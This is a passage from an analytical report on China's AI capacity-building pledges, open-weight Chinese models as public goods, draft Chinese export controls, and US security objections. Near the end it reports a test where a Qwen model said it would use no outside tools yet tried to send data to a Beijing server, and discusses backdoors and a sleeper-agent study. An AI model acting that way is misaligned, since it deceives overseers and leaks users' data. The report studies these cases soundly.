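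Meteorological Technology International names five of the seven countries: Pakistan, Ethiopia, Solomon Islands, Jordan and Sri Lanka. The other two are probably Djibouti and Mongolia. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025) reports that both received the city version at the 2025 launch.

Djibouti's case also shows that a system can be delivered months before it is due to enter service. Its representative accepted the system in July 2025 and an upgraded version at the next WAIC a year later, but the upgrade was not due to enter service until the end of 2026.

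The figure of 40 is even less certain. The Gansu Provincial Government's *China boosts global climate cooperation with AI-supported early warning system* reports that agencies in more than 40 countries "have accessed" MAZU through the cloud since 2024. But MAZU launched only in July 2025, so the count seems to include an earlier service that China later renamed. "Accessed" could also mean anything from daily use to a single login by a forecaster during a course. China Daily's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* makes a broader claim, that the Shanghai city system is going to "dozens of developing nations", but gives the same total of seven customised versions.

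Forecasters who use MAZU are its best judges, and Chinese official media have quoted a few. The Gansu article cites Sohail Babar Cheema of the Pakistan Meteorological Department on the cloud system. In ECNS's *China hailed for boosting global AI push* (2026), Philip Okello, principal meteorologist at Kenya's weather service, told a state-run news site that deeper cooperation with China could improve African forecasting. He was commenting on Xi's speech and expressing a hope for the future. A weather service could test whether MAZU works by comparing its warnings before and after adopting the system, counting the storms caught, the false alarms, and the hours of notice people received. Chinese officials repeat totals of countries and trainees, which could rise even if no forecast improved.

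### Training places

Xi's most precise pledge is to provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for people from developing countries over five years. The Foreign Ministry described a workshop at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026 as the first step in carrying it out, according to Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (2026). People from 37 countries attended for discussions and site visits.

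China held an earlier workshop at Tsinghua University in May 2025, with 37 participants from 35 countries (China Daily, 2025). In May 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said there had been three workshops over two years, attended by nearly 200 representatives in total, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. The workshops are part of the work of a group of UN members that China helped set up in 2024 for AI capacity-building.

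If all 200 attended the workshops, the average was about 65 participants per workshop. At that size, China would need about 15 workshops a year to fill 1,000 places, compared with one or two a year so far. It could reach that number more easily by counting other courses. The Chinese weather service says it has trained nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 developing countries and regions in early-warning technology since 2024. If courses like these count, the pledge is a modest expansion of what China already does. Xi did not say what would count, so in 2031 it may be hard to tell whether China has meaningfully kept the promise.

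The number is also small by the standards of Chinese aid. In 2024 China offered African countries alone 60,000 training places over three years, in all subjects.

A six-day visit can introduce an official to Chinese companies and to counterparts from other countries, but learning to train a language model or run a data centre takes months or years. Short visits may be reasonable, since most governments need officials who can write a contract for an AI system more than they need model builders. But they fall far short of enabling the independent AI development that Chinese diplomats describe as the goal.

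### Cooperation centres and group initiatives

In the same speech, Xi said China would "develop international AI application cooperation centers" with six groups of countries: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and CELAC, the bloc of Latin American and Caribbean states. He gave no budgets, locations or opening dates.

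Not all six centres are new. A China-BRICS AI centre opened in 2024, and Xi spoke of a centre with the Shanghai Cooperation Organization at its summit in September 2025. By October 2026 that centre had a director, Pan Jingyu. Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026) quotes Pan on the appeal of cheap Chinese models. The African Union centre was still a "proposal" when Elijah Mwangi, a Nairobi-based scholar, wrote about it for allAfrica in the autumn.

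The Shanghai Cooperation Organization also has a declaration on AI, signed in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, a newsletter's translation, shows that it commits members to little. Members are to connect their AI infrastructure, share teaching materials and use the organisation's network of banks to find investment. Project funding and cooperation on applications are both "on a voluntary basis". The text lists the leaders of nine member states as its authors, omitting India, the tenth member, though the summit's general declaration, made on behalf of all members, also has a passage on AI.

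At the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi proposed an open-source initiative. According to Mwangi, China would start a BRICS community for open-source AI, support joint work on large language models, and hold seminars and training. The seminars may or may not count towards the 5,000 places. The community could matter more if it gave developers in Brazil, Ethiopia or Indonesia a say in which languages the next Chinese models handle well. So far the community is a proposal, and developers in these countries can already download the models without joining it.

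### The October 2026 progress report

China published a report on the first two years of its capacity-building plan at a forum held from 23 to 25 October in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the report set out results, practical experience and "vivid cases", according to *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026), an account of his briefing in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He also listed three things China had done in 2024: the UN resolution, the group of friendly states and the plan itself. All three are diplomatic steps, and the newspaper quotes no totals for people trained or systems installed.

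Guo spent more time on principle, saying that every country has the right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). By the government's own public figures, China had delivered at least four workshops, weather training for nearly 1,000 people and seven customised versions of MAZU by that October. Most of these services help people use Chinese technology.

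### What companies and local developers have built

Chinese AI models have probably done more for independent development than the Chinese government's programmes, though local developers have done much of the work. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI built Sunflower, a model for the country's languages, on Qwen3. In November 2025, the government-funded programme AI Singapore released a version of its Southeast Asian model, SEA-LION, based on Qwen. In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Emirati company G42 built their reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen2.5. Each team keeps a working model on its own machines regardless of what Alibaba, Qwen's developer, does next.

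Other users simply run the models. Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, installed DeepSeek in its Dammam data centre in early 2025. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. This figure is a rough guide because Microsoft had to infer it and sells a competing product.

Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) adds that Chinese companies have made Arabic-language models for ordinary speakers, without naming any. One example is the Arabic model Huawei announced in Cairo in 2024. Arabic speakers can also use Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and ALLaM, from Saudi Arabia, both built for Arabic from the start. Luganda speakers have far fewer alternatives, so a Qwen derivative makes more difference to them.

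### What others offer

In September 2024, the same month as Wang Yi's plan, the US State Department announced a partnership with eight American technology companies, worth more than $100 million, to give developing countries access to models, computing credits and training. The Trump administration then closed the main American aid agency, and in July 2025 it ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. The United States now mainly offers AI for sale, on terms that favour American suppliers. China's free models look generous by comparison, although China has not said how much money it will commit to its own pledges.

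Germany has funded some of the data that China's programmes mostly leave out. Since 2019 its development ministry (BMZ) has worked with countries including Rwanda, Uganda and Ghana on open datasets, many of them recordings in African languages. The ministry also backs the Hamburg Declaration, whose signatories have run training courses and published models and datasets, according to BMZ's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs*. Like the Chinese progress report, the BMZ publication is a sponsor's account of its own work.

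Chinese weather forecasting also faces competition. In October 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 35 states support, released all its real-time forecast data under an open licence, including data from its own AI model. A national weather service with enough staff and a good enough connection can therefore compare Chinese forecasts with European ones. China's MAZU has the advantage of being a complete warning system that comes with training.

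The UN has the broadest mandate but little money. Its telecommunications agency, the ITU, runs training and sets standards. The ITU said in its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) that it needs extra funds for its AI work. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in poorer countries.

### Dependence

A country that takes a finished system from abroad may never learn to make its own. The United Nations' *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General on funding AI capacity, warns that countries without help building that capacity could end up only as consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or as suppliers of resources for it. The warning applies equally to American and Chinese cloud services. In comments to ECNS praising Xi's speech, Gordon K'achola, who runs the Africa Center for Diplomatic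 Affairs, similarly said that the goal for Africa is to "create and control their own AI".

The risk of relying on Chinese AI depends on what a country receives. Sunbird has its own copy of Qwen3, so if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, Sunbird would lose only later improvements. The Chinese weather service runs the cloud version of MAZU and could change it, charge for it or shut it down. Any of these could cause serious problems for a forecasting office that had trained its staff on MAZU and let its older tools lapse. China has given no sign that it plans to do this, and a dispute over money is a more likely cause than a political one. A weather office would still be wise to ask for a copy that runs on its own computers.

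At the September workshop, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, said the key to capacity-building was "not unilateral provision" but helping countries acquire underlying capabilities, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*. This is a good aim, but the largest numbers in China's pledges are for short courses and copies of a Chinese-made system.

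Defenders of the offer can also argue that nobody has to accept it, and that one more supplier gives poor countries more bargaining power. There is good evidence for this among developers. AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and switches when a better one appears. Governments can have less freedom to choose. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei chips and DeepSeek, but her office withdrew the remarks within a day. At the time, the US government was warning countries against Huawei's chips.

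Governments also need skill to choose between AI systems. At a session on the AI divide, a UN Development Programme speaker said that AI is already entering countries through procurement and outside vendors faster than their institutions can keep up (United Nations transcript, 2026). A ministry in that position may pick a system because it comes with donor support and a free course. It would benefit most from training in how to compare suppliers, preferably taught by someone who is not a supplier.

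## Whether Chinese open models are an international public good

Chinese diplomats use the phrase "international public goods" for many things that China supplies abroad, including the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. State media now apply it to AI. In August 2026, Xinhua wrote that China "has always been committed to making AI an international public good", and cited Chinese companies' open-weight models as its main evidence.

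The argument has four premises:

- **The weights are free to take.** Anyone can download them, wherever they live.
- **They lower costs.** Xinhua names Airbnb and Pinterest among the Western companies that use Chinese models, and accuses some American developers of keeping theirs closed to protect monopolies.
- **Poorer countries gain most.** Developers there can adapt a model and keep their data at home. Xinhua compares this to building a house instead of renting space in "someone else's walled garden".
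- **The supply will continue.** Xinhua assumes this without arguing for it. Evan Freidin comes closer in China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), where he takes Xi's July speech as a sign to the Global South that AI will not stay in the hands of American companies.

Freidin concedes that open weights carry a risk of misuse, which none of the four premises addresses.

### The economists' definition

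Economists define a public good by two properties: one person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can be excluded from using it. A lighthouse is the usual example. Bread has neither property. Pay television has only the first, because the company can cut off anyone who doesn't subscribe. Fish in the open sea have only the second, because anyone can catch them but every catch leaves fewer.

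The word "good" does not imply that the thing is beneficial. A published recipe for a nerve agent would qualify.

Published weights fit the definition of a public good well. Copying a file leaves the original intact, and copies of a popular release soon spread to several websites and thousands of private disks. The developer, which controlled all access before publication, can then hardly keep anyone out.

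Licences are a partial exception, because a developer can forbid some uses through a licence even though it cannot take the file back. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and both licences allow almost any use, including commercial use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds a condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Alibaba barred commercial use of one small Qwen2.5 model. These limits are mild, and Meta's Llama licences are stricter for very large companies, since those with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta's permission.

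Paid access through an app or API is both rival and excludable. Every request uses computing power that another customer could have used, and the provider can refuse anyone. OpenAI has blocked API traffic from China since July 2024. According to *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型* (2026), a Reuters report relayed by World Journal, a Chinese-language American newspaper, the US government asked Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its service worldwide for a time. The government wanted to keep foreigners from using the Fable and Mythos models, and there was no quick way to check users' nationality. Anthropic later reopened Fable to general users, but Mythos remained limited to some trusted American institutions.

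The Anthropic episode is strong evidence for the Chinese side, because no government could have withdrawn Kimi K3 in the same way once people had copied it. But the comparison is between open weights and paid access, and Chinese companies also sell paid access, such as Moonshot's API, which is no more a public good than Anthropic's.

### Who can run the models

People who run a model on their own machines often save memory by storing each parameter in 4 bits, where developers typically use 8 or 16. The model loses a little accuracy. Four bits are half a byte, so for Kimi K3:

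2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip built for AI calculations, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them have 1,410 gigabytes, just enough for the weights, with almost nothing left for users' conversations. The chips usually come eight to a server, so in practice an operator would need two servers, or sixteen chips. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $35,000 a month, however few people use the model.

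K3's mixture-of-experts design does not help much here. It reduces computation, but each token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them available. A hobbyist willing to accept very slow answers can leave most of the weights in ordinary memory or on a disk.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Hardware that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.3 GB | A phone |
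| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 4.1 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 16.4 GB | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 3 accelerators |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 9 accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 accelerators |

Qwen3-8B needs about 1/340 as much memory as K3. It can translate, summarise documents and answer questions about them on a laptop with no internet connection, and nobody can charge for it or switch it off. But it knows far fewer facts than K3, makes more mistakes and cannot manage long programming jobs. The models that anyone can run themselves are therefore not the ones that rival the best American systems.

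Open weights still help people who cannot run K3 themselves, because rival hosts compete on price, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. This supports the premise about costs, but the South Korean study found that the real saving was much smaller than the list prices implied.

The premise about poorer countries is harder to judge. Sunbird's Ugandan model is a good example in its favour. A ministry that uses K3 through a foreign host can choose its host, but it is still a tenant in Xinhua's comparison. Its claim to independence is weaker because it pays in foreign currency, needs a reliable connection and sends its data abroad.

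The companies that Xinhua names as users are American and European, probably because large firms in rich countries have the engineers to adapt a model and millions of customers over whom to spread the cost. These firms may well gain more money from Chinese models than all of Africa does. Developers in poor countries may gain more relative to what they had before, but nobody appears to have measured either gain.

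### Why companies give models away

Economists expect companies to produce too little of a public good, because they cannot charge for it. Chinese developers spend heavily on models and then publish them, so they must expect to gain in some other way.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, attributes much of the openness to the companies trailing the leaders. They gave up revenue by publishing weights but won trust, recognition and users around the world. Trust matters especially for a Chinese supplier. A foreign bank that would not send customer records to a server in Hangzhou may be willing to run a Hangzhou company's model on its own machines.

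Companies can also use free models to sell other products. Alibaba has a cloud business, and a programmer who starts with a free Qwen model may later rent computing power from Alibaba to run it. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia has a similar reason to promote open models, because people who run their own models need chips. Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

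The Chinese state gains influence from open models. If developers in Jakarta and Nairobi build on Qwen, China has more weight in debates over technical standards, and Washington finds it harder to isolate Chinese technology. The columnist Thorbecke describes this more critically in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, writing that China spent the better part of two years getting the world "hooked" on its cheap models.

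The models can still be public goods if companies release them out of self-interest, but the companies may stop when their interests change. A company that trails its rivals loses little by giving its models away, but once it leads, it may lose sales and help competitors copy its work. If that is right, openness should decline as Chinese companies catch up. The evidence so far is mixed. Moonshot published K3, the Chinese model closest to the American leaders at the time, but Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, and ByteDance sells its main Doubao models only as a service.

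### The export controls drafted in October 2026

The Chinese government can also interrupt the supply. Since 2001 the Commerce Ministry has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Companies can export other technologies freely but must register the contract. In 2020 the government added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance.

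Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a legal guide for Chinese technology companies, describes two steps for getting an ordinary licence. Before signing a contract, the exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, which has the science authorities review the technology. After signing, it applies again for the licence. Few companies had applied for such licences, according to the guide, and the results were not public.

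In mid-2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's best models. According to World Journal's account of the report, the talks covered closed models, some open-weight models and models not yet released. Officials were also worried about Mythos, which can find flaws in software, and wanted China to have a comparable system.

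On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Science Ministry published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the technology export catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks), computing clusters and information processing. In its analysis of the draft, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among the AI entries.

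The bans cover models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law), AI that writes and mutates malicious code, AI-assisted cyberattack, and agents for sensitive uses such as defence and critical infrastructure. The licence requirements cover the core technology of the most advanced models, models trained on "important data", agents above certain performance levels, and AI that helps find software flaws. They also cover designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or finer and for some advanced memory chips.

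In its answers to reporters (2026), reposted by the technology site IT Home, the Commerce Ministry justifies the list mainly by security. It argues that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malware against infrastructure and government systems, and that other large economies also have export controls. This is a reasonable defence of the entries on cyberattack, but it is less convincing for a rule about model size, which applies whether or not the model is dangerous. ChinaTalk classes the controls on leading models mainly as intellectual property protection.

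### Three tests and a disputed condition

"Core technology" includes finished weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods that make training faster or models cheaper to run. Publishing a technical report like the one Moonshot released with K3 could therefore also count as an export if it revealed how a covered model works. The draft would cover a model's core technology if the model met any one of three tests.

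A model meets the computing threshold if its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. That would take ten thousand chips about 116 days if each sustained a thousand trillion operations a second. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number. According to ChinaTalk, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models trained with the most computing used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. American chip controls are a large part of the reason they fall short.

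**Size.** It has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk, again using Epoch's data, found four Chinese entries above this threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It expects the next large models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai to cross it too. A company could avoid the test by building a model just below 2 trillion parameters.

**Ranking.** The model ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industry platforms. The draft lists overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide call volume, safety and training efficiency as possible measures and allows others, but does not specify which organisations or platforms qualify.

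Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on important data to be restricted. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to The Straits Times, the draft would restrict models that were trained on such data and also pass the size or ranking test. Shivam, citing the South China Morning Post, describes models trained on important data and models that pass a test as separate groups. ChinaTalk also treats passing a test as sufficient.

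The law firm gives the most detailed account, which supports the reading that the groups are separate. It describes an entry for models trained on important data, with two exceptions of its own. The first applies when important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the important data did not substantially advance core research in the field, the developer took the necessary security measures and the model does not reproduce the important data. The second applies when the important data are lawfully public. The firm warns that a model that qualifies for an exception may still fall under the entry for core technology.

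The difference would matter a great deal to Moonshot. If it trained a 3-trillion-parameter model entirely on public web pages, it would need a licence to license the weights abroad under the law firm's reading, which is probably correct, but could do so without asking the ministry under The Straits Times' reading.

### What the draft leaves free

The controls would not cover technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper. They also would not cover access to a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service, because the customer receives answers but not the model itself. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's device, but the law firm notes that the ministry has not fully defined them.

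The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases, with clearance more or less as soon as the company files. The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and to joint research that uses foreign resources. Shivam reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post it was unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice. Colville also thinks the paperwork could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. The risk is greater for hosts that want the weights before launch and for privately licensed models, because any cloud company can download a model once the developer has published it openly.

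The rules would also make it slightly easier to keep a model closed than to open it, because a company with a covered model could sell access worldwide without a licence but would have to apply for one before giving the weights away. The burden would be small if automatic licences are in fact granted automatically. Still, the arrangement is odd for a government that urges other countries to encourage open source.

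The ministry promises further help for exports that support capacity-building and technology-sharing among WAICO members. Economists call a benefit reserved for members a club good.

### How the rules would apply

Kimi K3 meets the size test with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published its weights in July, so the controls would not cover existing copies or new copies of the same files. They would apply to unpublished K3 material, such as intermediate checkpoints or training code, if a foreign company wanted to buy it. Moonshot would need an automatic licence to publish a successor of the same size.

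Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, is in the same position. The rules cover only what Alibaba has not already published. The size test matters more than these two models suggest because, according to The Straits Times, Alibaba said in September that it would develop models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test could require licences for models well under the size limit. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has only about 309 billion parameters, but in January 2026 it had more than a quarter of the traffic among the leading open models on OpenRouter. If the ministries accept OpenRouter as a large industry platform, a successor equally popular with programmers could need a licence because of its call volume. Even a model small enough for a laptop might need one if it ranked eighth in training efficiency, though the exemption for lightweight versions on users' devices might cover it, depending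 on the final definition.

The ranking test is also hard to apply because a company must decide whether to file before release, when its model has no public ranking. Cautious companies may file for every model, and others may rush their releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, since the rules would not cover published technology.

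### Registration since 16 October

From the announcement until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and exports that had already begun also require registration. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the requirement covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or letting it pass under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases.

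The company reports the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a reporting system, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases, where the developer signs no contract with the people who download the model.

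Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media outlet of the state broadcaster CCTV, said on 22 October that DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing (etnet, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). If true, the procedure took less than a week. But the outlet is state-owned and was defending state policy, and the report did not name the models. The case also involved registration, which is simpler than obtaining a licence.

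Yuyuan Tantian added that officials had consulted leading companies and adjusted the draft to meet some of their concerns. That fits with the Reuters account that officials had discussed limiting foreign access even to closed models, since the published draft does not restrict online services.

### Whether the supply will continue

The controls do not threaten the models Chinese companies have already published, and small models can stay useful for years. Large models become outdated faster, so anyone who relies on Chinese models to keep up with the best systems needs new releases.

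Thorbecke judges that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. This seems right, because nothing in the draft suggests a plan to end open releases, and a government with such a plan would be unlikely to promise automatic licences. But companies that can now decide for themselves to publish a very large model would need the government's permission, even if it came quickly. In a dispute with Washington, or after a serious misuse of a Chinese model, officials could delay that permission without passing a new law.

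Open models can be compared to GPS, which the American government provides free to the whole world and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Until 2000, however, the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and China built its own satellite system, BeiDou, partly to avoid depending on GPS. Published weights are safer than GPS in one respect, because nobody can remotely degrade a copy that has already been downloaded. Future models carry the same risk as GPS, because a state can decide to limit their release.

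Some defenders of the controls describe the models very differently from Xinhua, which called AI a "common asset of all humanity". HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary on a Hong Kong news site, praises the draft for treating China's leading technologies as strategic assets and for giving China leverage over the United States. It also stresses that ordinary cooperation and published technology remain unrestricted. HK01 does not speak for the government, and a country can share some of its technology while guarding the rest. But a model that a government holds back as a bargaining chip is not a public good.

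Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and there was no public sign of its adoption by late that month. The firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal still called it a draft in an article dated 17 November, but had used only documents published up to 17 October. A few weeks without an announcement would be normal. The ministry opened a consultation on battery technology in January 2025 and amended the catalogue that July. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the amended version in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). On a similar schedule, the AI rules would become final in the spring of 2027. The interim registration has no fixed end date and stays in force until the rules are final.

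## The security case against Chinese models and China's reply

While Beijing was drafting limits on exports of AI technology, Washington was restricting Chinese models already in the United States. American officials say that these models expose users' data, carry Communist Party censorship, help attackers and owe much of their quality to copying American models. The evidence and the remedy differ for each charge. For example, running a model on one's own computers protects private data but does not stop an attacker from using a downloaded copy of the same model.

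### Data and hidden behaviour

DeepSeek's own app and website send everything users type to a company in China. This was a main reason the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to drop DeepSeek. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the department said that DeepSeek keeps data on Chinese servers, collects personal details when people open accounts and could pass what federal employees type to the authorities.

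DeepSeek has handled data badly at least twice. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet. That April, South Korea's privacy regulator said DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance-affiliated cloud company without their consent. Neither case shows that Chinese officials read anyone's messages. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* also points out that the risks the department cites do not establish that DeepSeek transferred government data. But governments rarely wait for such proof before keeping their files off a foreign supplier's equipment. In 2023, for example, China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American chipmaker Micron on security grounds.

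Downloaded model weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves. The risk arises when someone connects the model to an agent program, which runs the commands the model writes. Data can then leak if the model writes a command to send it, the program runs that command and the network doesn't block the transfer.

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a case in which a downloaded model wrote such a command. Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running in a test environment with no internet connection, for a rule to detect malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no outside tools, then issued a command to upload a short test string to an Alibaba server in Beijing. The test environment blocked the command. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, the model did this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions.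 Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a developer plants in a model, usually one that appears only after a particular trigger. Outside researchers thought an accident was more likely than a backdoor. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workspaces and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's workspaces routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same during training, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*.

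Several security companies then reproduced the behaviour. The analyst Alex Colville summarised their work in his newsletter. Zenity Labs found that unprompted contact with an Alibaba server in Singapore began with the Qwen3.8 family, but it could not find a trigger. Vals AI found that many of the requests to Singapore involved hallucination, in which the model acted on things it had made up. Each company concluded that the behaviour was more likely an accident than a backdoor, but none ruled out a backdoor.

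Critics also objected to one of Cohere's methods, which gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the rest. This shows which addresses the model has memorised but not how often it would use them unprompted. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt came without such help, and published the logs. Cohere also competes with Alibaba for customers who want to run AI on their own machines, so it has a commercial interest in the story.

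Ruling out a backdoor is very hard. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Open weights let outsiders test a model freely, but nobody can yet read its parameters and list every input that might trigger a backdoor. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), a summary of reporting by the magazine Rest of World, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026.

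There is better evidence of unintended flaws. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of code written by a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that it ran itself. About 19% of the model's answers to ordinary prompts contained serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It suggested that training the model to avoid political topics had also made it worse at non-political coding tasks that mentioned them.

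Users can guard against most of these problems without knowing their cause by blocking an agent's outgoing connections and checking its code. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang advises companies to treat open models like any other program from the internet, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*.

### Censorship

Chinese law requires chatbots that serve the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test a model on questions sampled from a bank of at least 500 that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of the sample. Much of this behaviour comes from training, so it remains when a developer publishes the model's weights abroad.

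Hosted services add a filter on top. When testers asked the Qwen app what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, they received a "Content Security Warning" instead of an answer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s AI Chatbot Seemingly Admits Its Cloud Poses Potential Risks*. Such a filter runs on Alibaba's servers, so people who download a model do not get it.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, and repeated the experiment 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply.

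Some of this could come from training on the censored Chinese web, since a model can give little information about events missing from its training text. But the Chinese models also withheld more than the American ones on questions in English, which suggests deliberate tuning as well. Several of the models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were old by the time the study appeared, so newer ones may have different rates.

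The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested for slanted answers. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. If other models follow this pattern, censorship is a bigger concern for a developer in Taiwan or Singapore whose customers write in Chinese than for one in Nairobi.

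Further training can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model answered these questions and performed as well as before in mathematics and reasoning.

But the change may not survive when the model is compressed to use less memory. Rager, Wendler, Gandikota and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). At full precision it did not revert to the official line, but some of the refusals returned in a compressed copy. Anyone who removes a slant therefore needs to test the compressed copy that people will run.

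Refusals are also easier to find than omissions. An answer about Xinjiang that lists new roads and leaves out the detention camps looks normal. This is a problem for a ministry building a history tutor with Qwen, though a company using the model to sort invoices can ignore it.

Supporters of Chinese models can reply that every developer's values shape its model, and that only open weights let users change those values. This is a good argument for choosing open models over closed ones, but open weights don't help users who never learn that the model has such values or who lack the skill to change them.

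### Misuse

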